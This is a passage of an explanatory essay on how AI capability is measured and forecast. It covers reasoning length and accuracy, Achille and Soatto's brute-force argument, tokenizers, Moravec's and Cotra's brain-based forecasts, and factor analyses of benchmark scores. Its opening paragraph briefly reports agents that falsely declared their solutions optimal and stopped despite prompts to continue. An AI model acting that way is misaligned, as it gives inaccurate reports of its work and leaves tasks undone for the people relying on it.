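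*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested later models on different puzzles. GPT-5's accuracy still fell steeply, from 83.8 percent on the easiest puzzles to 5.7 percent on the hardest. But token counts were several times higher on the hardest puzzles, so the drop in tokens that Shojaee and colleagues saw may be specific to certain models or puzzles. Training partly determines when a model stops. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes one long run in which agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue.

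### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Hard puzzles produce both longer answers and more wrong ones, so length and error go together across puzzles of different difficulty. To find out whether length itself causes errors, researchers have to vary it on the same questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models different reasoning budgets. They also let models reason freely, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

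In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statistics, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent right when it reasoned at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 to 30 percent as its reasoning grew longer, but only when the model chose how long to reason. In that case, confusion may have caused the longer reasoning, rather than the reverse. The Claude result is stronger evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

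Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the model a few solved examples largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the problem, and not every model had it. OpenAI's o3 improved with a larger reasoning budget when the distraction was computer code, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did find a decline on real AIME problems, in two open models with 32 billion parameters. Extra tokens brought smaller and smaller gains, and beyond 12,000 tokens they lowered accuracy. This is a bigger problem for token count as a measure than diminishing returns, because a higher count may accompany either better or worse performance, even in the same model.

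### Achille and Soatto on brute force

Achille and Soatto of Amazon Web Services argue that with unlimited compute a system could solve problems without any intelligence. Their argument applies to tasks whose solutions can be checked, such as proving a theorem when a program can verify proofs. A solver could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check each one. It would eventually find a proof if one existed, without having studied any mathematics, but the time needed grows exponentially with the proof's length. Learning can only save this solver time, because it would eventually succeed anyway.

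Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the information that past data share with the solution, which is the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's shortest description. If studying old proofs makes a new one 20 bits shorter to describe, the search can be up to 2^20 (about a million) times faster. A system must have learned something to find solutions faster than brute force, but with no time limit it can do without learning. Achille and Soatto call the brute-force solver a savant, and warn that rising benchmark scores may come with less and less insight. They would judge intelligence by success per unit of time or compute.

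Lucky guesses do not help a system on this measure. Finding a secret n-bit key by trying every possibility takes up to 2^n steps. A machine that guesses the first k bits and searches the rest takes only up to 2^(n−k) steps, but its guess is right with probability 2^(−k). Dividing the time by that probability gives 2^n again.

The same division works for the model with a 5 percent success rate. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a success takes 200,000 tokens on average, whether the user allows ten attempts or a hundred. For a better model that succeeds 40 percent of the time, a success takes 25,000. Ten attempts by the weaker model are about as likely to produce a success as one attempt by the better model, but the weaker model uses eight times as many tokens per success.

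If two systems solve the same problems equally often, the one that uses more compute is less intelligent by Achille and Soatto's standard. In Altman's formula, by contrast, spending more on answers means more intelligence. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, examined over 100 million positions per second. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go, a more complex game, while examining orders of magnitude fewer.

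The proposal doesn't settle how to compare systems with different strengths. A pocket calculator has an excellent rate of success per operation, but only at arithmetic. Comparing it with other systems requires deciding which tasks count and by how much, and Achille and Soatto say that the right balance between time and accuracy depends on the task and the user. They also admit that tasks with a checker are a narrow class. And the rate measures efficiency in solving problems, not in learning from a few examples.

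### What a token counts

Measuring success per unit of compute requires a unit, and in practice people mostly count tokens. But tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between models, so a higher token count doesn't necessarily mean more thinking. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens with one tokenizer and 9 with another. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) found that counts for the same text varied across tokenizers by a factor of 1.22 in English, but by a factor of over 5 in Tamil and Khmer. Llama 3's tokenizer needs 7.65 times as many tokens for a text in Tamil as for the same text in English, while Gemma 3's needs 1.47 times as many.

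*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains that measuring loss per letter instead of per token avoids this problem. This measure helps less with reasoning, because each model writes its own text.

The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters does nearly nine times as much per token as one with 8 billion. Within one model, later tokens take more than earlier ones because there is more preceding text to use. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues put the extra operations for each token at about 2 × layers × width × number of preceding tokens. After 100,000 tokens, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288 would do about 236 billion operations for each new token on top of the usual 350 billion.

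Token totals also depend on what researchers count. Liu and colleagues count everything an agent rereads, so an agent that takes 1,000 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens reaches 100 million while writing very little. *Infrathon* leaves hidden reasoning out of its counts. Achille and Soatto cite evidence that a model can sometimes reach the right answer after writing only dots, so the words a model writes may not contain its reasoning.

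The best case for counting tokens is local, like Barak's case for FLOP. *Stateless Language Agents* argues that, with the model and settings fixed, total tokens give a controlled and reproducible scale, whereas the compute used in an hour depends on how many agents run at once. *Think Fast* (2026) found that reasoning tokens rise fairly regularly with human effort, by roughly 15 times for problems that take people ten times as long. Such token counts are a reasonable guide to how hard a problem is, but two models that both solve it may need very different numbers of tokens.

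## Forecasts from the brain: neurons and operations per second

The human brain is the one system that nearly everyone accepts as generally intelligent. If the brain computes, one can estimate how many operations it performs per second, work out when machines will perform as many, and treat that date as a forecast of human-level AI. People have made such forecasts for fifty years. These forecasts use computing power to compare brains with machines, which is much bolder than Barak's use of FLOP to compare models that share a design.

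### Moravec's millionfold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec blamed the disappointing progress of AI on computers being about a million times too weak. He was then a graduate student at Stanford, working on robots that could see.

Moravec got his figure in two ways. The first started from the eye, where layers of nerve cells perform simple operations on an image, such as finding edges. He judged the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer that performs one such operation, and he assumed the eye handled ten images per second. That makes 10,000 simple operations per second, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a program can skip parts of the picture.

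The second estimate covered the whole brain. Moravec reasoned that a stationary rock does little computing because it is predictable, and he measured computing power by the number of different states a system can reach in a given time. He assumed the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing once per millisecond. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The PDP-10's maximum was 2.7 × 10^7 bits per second, roughly a million times less.

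This measure is a true quantity because it has a zero and the powers of two independent machines can be added. But it measures only how varied and unpredictable a system's states are, so forty billion electronic coins, each flipped every millisecond, would get the same score as the brain.

Moravec expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars could buy human equivalence by about 1986. Someone at Stanford wrote a sharp reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which survives in a file under the initials of John McCarthy, who headed the AI laboratory there. The writer doubted that even a billion times more power would be enough with the ideas of the day, and suspected that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence with good enough programs. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should have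 been able to process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed were missing, the laboratory should already have had very slow human-level vision.

The argument is good against the idea that computing power is enough. It is weaker against Moravec's claim that faster machines would let researchers try many competing schemes and keep the ones that worked, and the writer conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase. Later experience has favoured Moravec's claim. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes a researcher who spent months designing clever networks at Oxford, lost in 2021 to a simple system with far more pre-training compute, and then found the same lesson in Moravec's essay.

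The forecast dates were less accurate. In 1988 Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed. His estimate of that speed at the time was 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers passed it in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

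### Cotra's six anchors

Moravec's estimates cover the computing power needed to run a mind but not to train one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the algorithms of 2020, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then asked when a developer could afford that much compute, given falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms.

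The first question can be answered from the brain in more than one way, because it is unclear what counts as training a brain. Cotra used six candidate answers, or anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives her median estimate for each, after adjustments.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's operations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
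| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after up to about 30 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
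| Evolution | All the operations of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, a wide range for a quantity used to forecast when an event will happen.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

where F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She set it at about 10^16, ten times her central figure for the brain, because the networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than brains. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, which she got by assuming that the model would have roughly the same ratio of operations to parameters as existing networks. KP^α is the number of training examples that such a model needs,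 with K and α taken from scaling laws.

H is the effective horizon, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second. One that handles customer service calls might need a few minutes, though Cotra thought it could learn much of the job from shorter stretches. Abilities that evolution shaped over generations might need years. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

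With a short horizon, dividing 10^32 operations by 10^16 operations per second gives 10^16 subjective seconds of training, or about 300 million years. The forecast is about a wasteful kind of neural network and has little to do with how people learn.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These estimates average over the anchors and include the forecast of what developers could afford.

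### What it means to pass the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to work out. Its figure for the brain comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals passing through synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly once a second or somewhat less. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he says 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, which might be very hard to write.

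Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so

10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations.

Google's PaLM had already passed this figure in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Published estimates put xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the raw figure of 10^24. Even if the brain performs 10^17 operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for signalling, it would perform 10^26 operations in a lifetime, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

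Human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, so Cotra started from a median about a thousand times higher than 10^24, at 10^27. That still implied a substantial chance that the compute DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was enough to train a transformative model. Since nobody had trained one, she raised the median to 10^28 and gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

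Grok 4's raw compute is a twentieth of 10^28 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is for the algorithms of 2020, and later algorithms do more with each operation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30 percent a year, while later data suggest that it triples each year. Over five years, 30 percent annual growth multiplies Grok 4's compute by 3.7, to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is well short of the adjusted anchor. Annual tripling multiplies it by 243, to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is well past the anchor.

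Passing the raw figure refutes the simple claim that a neural network trained with as many operations as a human lifetime will be as capable as an adult. It doesn't test whether 10^24 operations would be enough with a better learning method. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* argues for taking that possibility seriously because the brain's learning algorithm is a different kind from a deep network's and need not follow the same scaling laws. The two totals also don't cover the same work, since a network starts from random numbers and a baby starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. The ratio of 500 doesn't measure Grok 4's intelligence relative to an adult's.

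### Neurons in elephants, birds and people

If computing power measured intelligence across such different systems, there should be some sign of this among animals, and Moravec thought there was. He matched a thousand neurons with slugs, a million with bees, and a hundred billion with animals close to humans in intelligence.

Neuroscientists have since made much better counts. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues break brain tissue down into a liquid, stir it until it is uniform, and count the cell nuclei in small samples. The figures below come from their work, including *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), and from *Birds Have Primate-like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016), by Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and others.

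| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex (for the bird, the pallium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The macaw's pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex, has slightly more neurons than the monkey's cortex, although the monkey's brain is four times as heavy. Brain mass and total neurons therefore look like poor measures of intelligence, and Herculano-Houzel has argued that the number of neurons in the cortex is a much better one.

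The cortex may be the right place to count neurons, since it does much of the perceiving and planning. But choosing a region after seeing which one puts humans on top risks circularity, as effective compute does. Humans also don't come top in every count of cortical neurons. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure, although they used a different counting method.

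There is also no agreed ranking of animals to check a measure against. Moravec wrote that modern man was "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet", a claim disputed in the comments filed under McCarthy's initials. Moravec was impressed that crows can tell at a glance how many things are in a group of up to seven, whereas people manage three or four. Ranking animals by number sense will give a different order from ranking them by language.

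Comparisons within one species avoid some of these problems. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of brain volume and IQ, covering more than 8,000 people, and found a correlation of 0.24. Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 in over 13,000 British adults, and Pietschnig and colleagues again found about 0.24 in a larger analysis in 2022. Gignac and Bates (2017) argued that the correlation is near 0.4 with good tests, after correcting for samples with an unusually narrow range of ability.

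A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. A correlation of 0.4 would raise that to only 16 percent. At 0.24, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have an expected IQ of about 104, but their scores vary nearly as widely as those of the whole population. A bigger brain may help a little, but volume would be a poor substitute for an IQ test. Volume is also an imperfect measure of neuron count, and a worse one of operations per second, so these studies don't directly test the quantity that Moravec and Cotra used.

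### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects to the whole method of forecasting AI from the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy in different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how each uses it.

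He gives one difference that doesn't depend on unknown details. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain makes up for slow parts by running a huge number of them at once. A computer that performs 1,000 steps one after another can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps, but the reverse is often impossible, because a later step may depend on the result of an earlier one. A spreadsheet program on a computer that ran at 100 steps per second might need a billion processors to be usable, but that number would be a poor measure of how much computation a spreadsheet requires. By the same reasoning, a fast serial machine might need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same thinking.

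Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, what researchers know, and how much computing power AI would need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the available computing power, and measuring the retina more carefully doesn't help with the other two.

The comparison with watts goes a bit too far. In machine learning, more compute regularly produces better models, whereas wasting more electricity as heat doesn't make a chip better. This makes compute a more sensible basis for forecasts than energy, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a brain's operations into a machine's.

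Defenders reply that the anchors don't need an exact rate. Epoch AI describes training one big model as an unusually brute-force approach, which could make its cost a "soft upper bound". Developers who could afford to build transformative AI that way would do so or find a cheaper way. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, called this "bounding, not pinpointing" in the title of a follow-up to Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*.

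An upper bound claims much less than a measurement. If a 40-kilometre road connects two villages, nobody has to walk further than that between them, but there may be a shortcut, and a person who has walked 20 kilometres across the fields is not necessarily halfway there. Likewise, 10^35 FLOP could be enough for transformative AI even if 10^34 FLOP would not produce a tenth of it, or any other fixed share. The reply therefore works even if intelligence isn't a quantity.

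The upper bound holds only if the assumed method would work given enough compute. Yudkowsky doubted this, and guessed that the GPT design would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Models that descend from that design have gone well beyond GPT-4, so his guess now looks wrong, although newer training methods account for some of the progress. Cotra also gave a median date, which requires an estimate of how likely each amount of compute is to be enough, as well as an upper bound. Facts about the brain are little help in making that estimate.

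### From brain estimates to task lengths

The growth rates mattered more than the anchors. Astral Codex Ten reports a comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra's assumptions implied effective compute would grow 3.6 times a year, while the actual figure was 10.7. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35, near the middle of Cotra's range, takes about 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second. Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent the least time on that part. By 2022, her median forecast had moved from about 2050 to 2040.

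With the corrected rates, a later version of her model gives a date of about 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. Astral Codex Ten counts this in the method's favour but admits it might be luck. Agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence, since the event hasn't happened yet. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

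The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now relies mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 50% of the time. The group has guessed that AI systems will need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously speed up their own development. It still treats growth in compute as a cause of progress in its forecasts, but it judges how far AI has come by the tasks AI can do.

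## Factor analysis of AI benchmarks: one ability or several

It is hard to compare AI systems by the tasks they can do, because there are thousands of tasks and no model is best at all of them. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, and since the early twentieth century many have looked for a single ability that helps people on all the tests. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, machines may also have such an ability, in differing amounts.

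### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, g, contributes to all of them. The pattern is very reliable. Two mental tests typically have a correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

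In Spearman's model, each score has two parts:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

A test's loading measures how strongly the test depends on g. With scores on a common scale, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Nobody observes g directly, so researchers use factor analysis to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. They add further factors if one isn't enough.

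Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis but assumes nothing about what produces the scores. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.

1. Rescale every column to the same average and the same spread, so that each test counts equally.
2. Give each test a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights that make these totals differ as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must sum to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always win.) This total is the first principal component.
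3. Find the next most variable total that has no correlation with the first, and continue until there are as many components as tests.

Researchers usually report how much of the variation in the scores the first component accounts for. If every pair among k tests had the same correlation r, its share would be

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of people, the first principal component accounts for 54 percent of the variance in twelve tests and 62.5 percent in four. Even if the tests are uncorrelated, it accounts for 25 percent in four. A short list of tests therefore makes one ability look more dominant than a long list does.

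### A summary or a cause

A large first component means that one number summarizes the scores well, but it doesn't explain why. The scores may have a common cause, as when an infection produces fever, aches and tiredness, and a drug that cures the infection relieves all three. Or the number may only be a summary. Countries with good roads also tend to have good schools and hospitals, so one could give each country a score for "development", but a government can raise that score only by improving the roads, schools or hospitals themselves. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes a similar distinction between psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, and psychological g, a single capacity that produces the regularity.

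Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, argued in 1916 that the regularity could arise without the capacity. Suppose a mind has thousands of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses 81 percent of the abilities and another uses 64 percent, about 52 percent will serve both, because 0.81 × 0.64 = 0.52. When all the abilities matter equally, the correlation between the tests is the shared proportion divided by the square root of the product of the two proportions:

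0.52 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72

Spearman's model gives the same correlation for loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, which are the square roots of 0.81 and 0.64. The match holds for any proportions, so the correlations alone can't show which account is right.

Language models could easily fit Thomson's account. In Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, a larger network has more separate skills, so it would do better on almost any test even though none of the skills is general.

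### Counting factors in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found that three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82 percent of the variation. The language modelling factor is close to loss, because its tasks score how well a model predicts text. Its correlation with reasoning was weak (0.22) and, with so few models, could be due to chance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at prediction, so ranking them by loss would have underrated their reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as Burnell and colleagues expected from such a small sample.

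In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed how 591 models from a public leaderboard scored on twelve tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. A theory of human intelligence had led them to expect four separate abilities below the general one, but that statistical model failed. The one that worked had a general factor, which accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent.

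Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve came from the MMLU exam questions, and three groups of knowledge questions correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. None of the twelve tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore use the term "general ability" instead of "general intelligence" and leave open whether the models show intelligence or only learned achievement.

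Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation across ten widely used benchmarks. They also gave a few models Raven's Progressive Matrices, which psychologists regard as a classic test of reasoning about new problems. The test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. When the models took the test as images, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their benchmark averages. With ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the result is a reason to try more unusual tests but doesn't refute the general factor. Scores on the full set of psychological tests correlated strongly with the benchmark averages (0.86).

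Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses the most varied set of tests, all from 2023 or later. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". Most models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI estimated the missing scores using the five most similar models. This may strengthen the first component a little, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on the rest.

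The remaining large analysis comes from a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor 66%, one weaker factor |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | First component about 50%, second borderline |
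| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Single factor 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest factor 72% of the shared variation |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different numbers of tests and Kearns counted only the variation that the tests share. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors all correlate positively. One could therefore place a general factor above them, as psychologists do with people's verbal and spatial abilities.

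Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks by how they rank models, which avoids assuming that equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch treats this agreement as a reason for combining benchmarks into a single index. But if scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will put a random pair of models in opposite orders about 23 percent of the time.

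### Comparing models of the same date

Most new models beat older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can create a general factor. Suppose that in any one year, models' scores on a chess test and a law test are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 5 points on each, but the average on both tests rises from 40 to 60 to 80 over three years. Pooling the three years gives a correlation of 0.91 between the tests. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

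Krakauer's 90 percent figure comes from 19 models with scores on MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on each test. Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The first component's share then fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between tests stayed positive.

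The models in Ilić and Gignac's study support the same conclusion. Ilić and Gignac drew them from a larger pool, and the middle half of that pool joined the leaderboard within about 100 days of one another. Joining dates are only a rough guide to age, because an old model can join late, but rising scores over time probably explain little of the general factor in their study. A general factor still seems to appear among models of similar age, though it is weaker than the pooled figures suggest.

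Krakauer also split the models into four periods. For this he left out GPQA, which many older models had not taken.

| Period | Models | Share of first component (four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that the peak occurred because all the laboratories were training larger models on more text in 2023, so their models improved at everything together. The laboratories later specialized, and the last period includes reasoning models such as o1.

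The fall to 64 percent is very weak evidence for this, because the last period has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a significance test. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the period before, the first component reached 64 percent one time in twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four models. The figure is also close to what people's scores on four tests would give, which is about 60 percent by the formula above, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.50.

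The fall between the two middle periods has better support. On all five tests, with seven models in each period, the share dropped from 92 to 77 percent. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain this, since hardly any trend is visible within six months. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, long enough for rising scores to strengthen its correlations. The tests were also getting too easy, with average scores rising from 59 to 80 percent. Once every model scores above 90 percent on a test, the remaining differences come mostly from slips and faulty questions, so they no longer match the differences on other tests, even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

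Krakauer also concludes that more of one ability comes at the expense of another, because most of the correlations left among the five tests after he subtracted the first component were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself is a simpler explanation. A student who is above her own average in some subjects must be below it in others, and with five tests that count about equally, this arithmetic alone makes the remaining correlations average about −0.25. It doesn't determine which tests group together, so the groupings are more informative. Competition mathematics went with science questions, and school arithmetic went with programming.

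### Shared text and known tests

Comparing models released at the same time still leaves some confounds. Developers train on much the same internet text, and a model that learns more from it will improve in law and chemistry together simply because the text covers both. Developers also work to raise their scores on all the benchmarks people watch, whereas people taking an intelligence test have seldom spent years preparing for each part of it.

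Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both worlds. Epoch considers Claude slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

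The difference matters for forecasts. In the deep world, progress on today's benchmarks should carry over to tasks that nobody has prepared a model for. In the contingent world, progress can still be broad, but only as long as developers keep working on each task. Epoch suggests testing which world we are in with a benchmark that measures something unusual, but outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they don't know what would be unusual for it.

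Training experiments would be more informative than further correlations. If a laboratory gave one copy of a model extra training in programming alone, and its scores in law and medicine also rose, a common ability would be a plausible explanation. If only programming improved, the correlation between programming and law across existing models would look more like the correlation between good roads and good hospitals, which occur together because rich countries can pay for both.

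### Model size and the main component

If we measured the harvest of beans, lettuces and onions on a hundred plots with different rainfall, the wetter plots would yield more of everything. The first component would mostly measure rainfall, and nobody would infer a general ability that the crops share. Compute could similarly be a common cause of high benchmark scores without being an ability.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, after leaving out two very large models. This is well above the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, but parameter count accounts for only 29 percent of the variation in scores. Most of the gain in score came below about 10 billion parameters.

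Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor mainly reflects model size. He used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. The log of the parameter count accounted for 47 percent of the variation in his largest factor. When he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the correlation between mental tests in people.

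Kearns mainly argues that the dominant factor disappears once model size is included in the analysis. In its place he found three large factors, which account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. But he also changed the scale of the scores in this analysis, from the proportion of right answers, p, to roughly the logit, log(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for nearly twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60. Kearns also ran an analysis with the new scale but without size, and the three factors were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The change of scale had therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference.

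Whether these models appear to have one main ability or three depends on whether equal steps in ability correspond to equal steps in percentage points or in logits. Researchers have to answer that question before they start a factor analysis, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the analysis to show that ability is a quantity.

Kearns also describes the observational scaling laws that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. They collected scores on seven benchmarks for 77 models. The first component accounted for about 80 percent of the variation, and the first three for nearly 97 percent. They treated these three components as a model's capabilities and related each one to training compute:

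S = t log C + v

where S is the capability, C is compute, and t and v are constants for a family of models, such as Llama 3.1. Within a family, this has the same form as Altman's formula. But every family has its own constants, so the same compute buys different amounts of capability in different families. This fits Barak's description of FLOP as a local unit.

Ruan and colleagues used the method to forecast stronger models' performance from weaker models' scores. They did this for complex tasks, including some of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. According to Kearns, these forecasts were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter counts. The components therefore contain information about a model's abilities that its size and training compute do not.

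Kearns's method had a lower average error than Ruan and colleagues' in predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis, but the difference was small enough to be chance, so it would be hard to choose between one factor and three from their predictions.

### Profiles instead of totals

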